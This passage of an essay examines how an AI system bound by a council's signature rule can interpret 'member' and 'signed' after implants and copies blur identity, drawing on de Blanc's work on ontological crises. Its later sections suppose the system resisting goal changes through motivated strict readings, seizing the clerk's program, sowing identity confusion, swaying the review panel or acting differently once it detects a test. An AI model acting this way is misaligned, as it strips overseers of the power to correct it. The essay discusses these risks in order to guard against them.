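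Dworkin's argument supports patients' control over their own lives, but a council's order to change an AI system's goals mostly affects other people. If a council member develops severe dementia, the council should replace her. It has no reason to count her present signature or to treat a letter she wrote ten years ago as her vote on a text she never saw.

Suppose instead that a healthy member once wrote, "If I ever vote to remove the shutdown rule, ignore me." She now votes to remove it. A change of opinion, even a complete one, doesn't make her a different person. By Dworkin's reasoning, her new decision overrides the old one because she made it while able to decide. Her letter is still a good reason for the clerk to ask what changed her mind and whether somebody has threatened her.

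### When a better model has no "members" in it

In each of these cases, people can look at the facts and decide what "member" should mean. An AI system that has to obey the council may need to decide this too. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that Bostrom and Shulman adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing that its basic categories are in question. The council's clause has the same weakness because it relies on the words "member" and "signed".

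Suppose that in 2050 an order arrives with three signatures. Two are from ordinary members, and the third is from a member whose implant does much of her remembering and helps her weigh reasons. A copy of the implant's software, with the same memories, runs on a server with her consent. She used the signing key with her own hand, but the copy objects to the order. The AI system can describe every event in her brain, the implant and the server, but nothing in that description corresponds exactly to one member making one decision. The order has three valid signatures if a member is an enrolled human body, but only two if a member is whatever carries on her memories and reasoning, because she is then divided about the order.

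de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described the general problem. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists in the world. If programmers state its goal in terms of one model and the agent then adopts a better one, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. He calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not contain them at all.

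De Blanc's proposal is to translate the new model back into the old one. Let *U*(*o*) be the value that the original goal gives to each state *o* of the old model. For each state *s* of the new model, a translation φ gives the probabilities, φ(*o* | *s*), with which *s* corresponds to each old state. The value of *s* is then

*U*₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) · *U*(*o*),

summed over all the old states. To find φ, a program also builds a translation in the opposite direction. It adjusts both until each model, with the help of the translations, predicts as closely as possible what the other predicts about the results of actions and about what the agent will see.

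He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. The program matched the new right-hand end to the old one with near certainty, so the goal still applied. It matched the new middle position about equally to the old second and third positions. If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the new middle position would have been worth about 0.5.

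An agent choosing where to stand can respond to a value of 0.5 by looking for a better position, but the value is much less useful for counting signatures. If the member with the implant counts as half a member, the order has two and a half signatures, but the engineers must either load the new goals or not. The 0.5 is also not the chance that she really signed. If Parfit is right, there may be no further fact to discover. A system that added such fractions could also accept six half-signatures as a quorum of three.

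De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states, requires too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same. It also matches the two models by their structure, without considering why anyone wanted the goal.

Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which don't change when its model does. In the council's case, an order would be valid whenever the clerk's program reported "accepted". But de Blanc objects that an input is only a stand-in for what people care about, and that the agent may try to manipulate it. An AI system with that rule could fully satisfy it by taking control of the clerk's program.

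### Four ways to apply the old rule

The system could accept only orders that are valid on every reasonable reading of the rule. It would then refuse the order from 2050, and nobody could get a false order through by exploiting an ambiguity. The strongest objection is that the system could deadlock. If there are ten readings and each wrongly rejects 5% of genuine orders, independently of the others, only about 60% of genuine orders pass all ten. The council might not be able to repair the rule either, because amending the clause requires the same signatures. Anyone who liked the current goals could block every change by persuading three members to get implants.

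It could instead ask what the rule is for, as the Dutch court did with the patient's request. The council presumably wanted three separate people to judge the order and answer for it afterwards. The member with the implant has read the text and can explain her decision, which is a good argument for counting her. But she has the same memories and ways of reasoning as the copy on the server, so if the copy's objection is a good one, she may have overlooked it. The rule's purpose doesn't settle whether to count her, and whoever weighs these considerations gains power over the result. *Euthanasia in cases of dementia, a slippery slope sentence* (2020), published by FIAMC, an international federation of Catholic doctors, similarly complained that the Dutch ruling left the interpretation to doctors. Dutch law at least has committees that review what the doctor did. An AI system that interpreted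 its own rule would need a similar check before it acted.

The system could also refer the question to a body named in advance, such as the council's independent panel, but somebody would still have to authenticate the panel. Its members could have implants and copies too, and if a second panel identified the first, a third would have to identify the second. In practice, the chain has to end with something that people outside the system recognise and use, as Hart thought legal systems do. The panel would therefore be easier to trust if it met in public and announced its procedure beforehand, as ICANN did when it changed its ceremony during the pandemic. An impostor panel would then have to deceive everyone watching as well as the system.

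Finally, the system could keep its old goals until humans restate the rule. This seems the most modest response, and it gives people time to think. But the system could get stuck, because people may not agree on which humans are entitled to restate the rule, and any harm the old goals cause would continue in the meantime. Keeping the old goals may not even be strictly possible. If the system's goal is to protect "patients" and its concept of a patient is no longer clear, it must keep interpreting that word while it waits.

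Combining these approaches would work better than using any one alone. The system could obey an order to pause if it were valid on any reasonable reading, but obey an order to change its goals only if it were valid on all of them. It would send disputed orders to the panel and keep its old goals in the meantime. Pausing on an invalid order could still do harm, but a dispute about personal identity would no longer prevent anyone from stopping the system.

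### What the system stands to gain

The AI system has a stake in how the rule is read, because the reading determines whether its goals change. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps it, so a system that cares about its present goals has a reason to prefer a strict reading when an order would replace them. It has a reason to prefer a loose reading when it wants an order to succeed. It needn't be lying in either case. People often find arguments for convenient conclusions more convincing, and training could produce the same tendency in a machine.

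Engineers can test whether the content of an order affects whether the system accepts its signatures by giving the system pairs of imaginary cases with identical signatures but different orders. Suppose it accepts the signatures 90% of the time when the order would extend its current goals but 60% of the time when the order would reverse them, a difference the signatures can't explain. Equal rates would be weaker evidence that the content has no effect, because a system that detected the test could treat both orders alike and then behave differently when a real order arrived.

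A system could also benefit from creating confusion about who the members are. If its goals stay in place when identity is ambiguous, the system has a reason to encourage members to use copies and implants, perhaps by honestly describing how convenient they are. It has a reason to influence the panel if the panel decides such cases. The council therefore shouldn't let the system choose the members' devices, select the panel or write the only summary of a dispute.

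The council could settle many of these questions while everybody still agrees who the five members are. Every January, the members could sign a short statement defining "member" and "signed", covering any new technology that one of them plans to use. A member who wanted an implant would have to wait until the council had decided how her vote would count. The statement couldn't cover a technology that nobody had imagined, but with a yearly review the council would probably deal with each change before two readings of its rule gave different answers.
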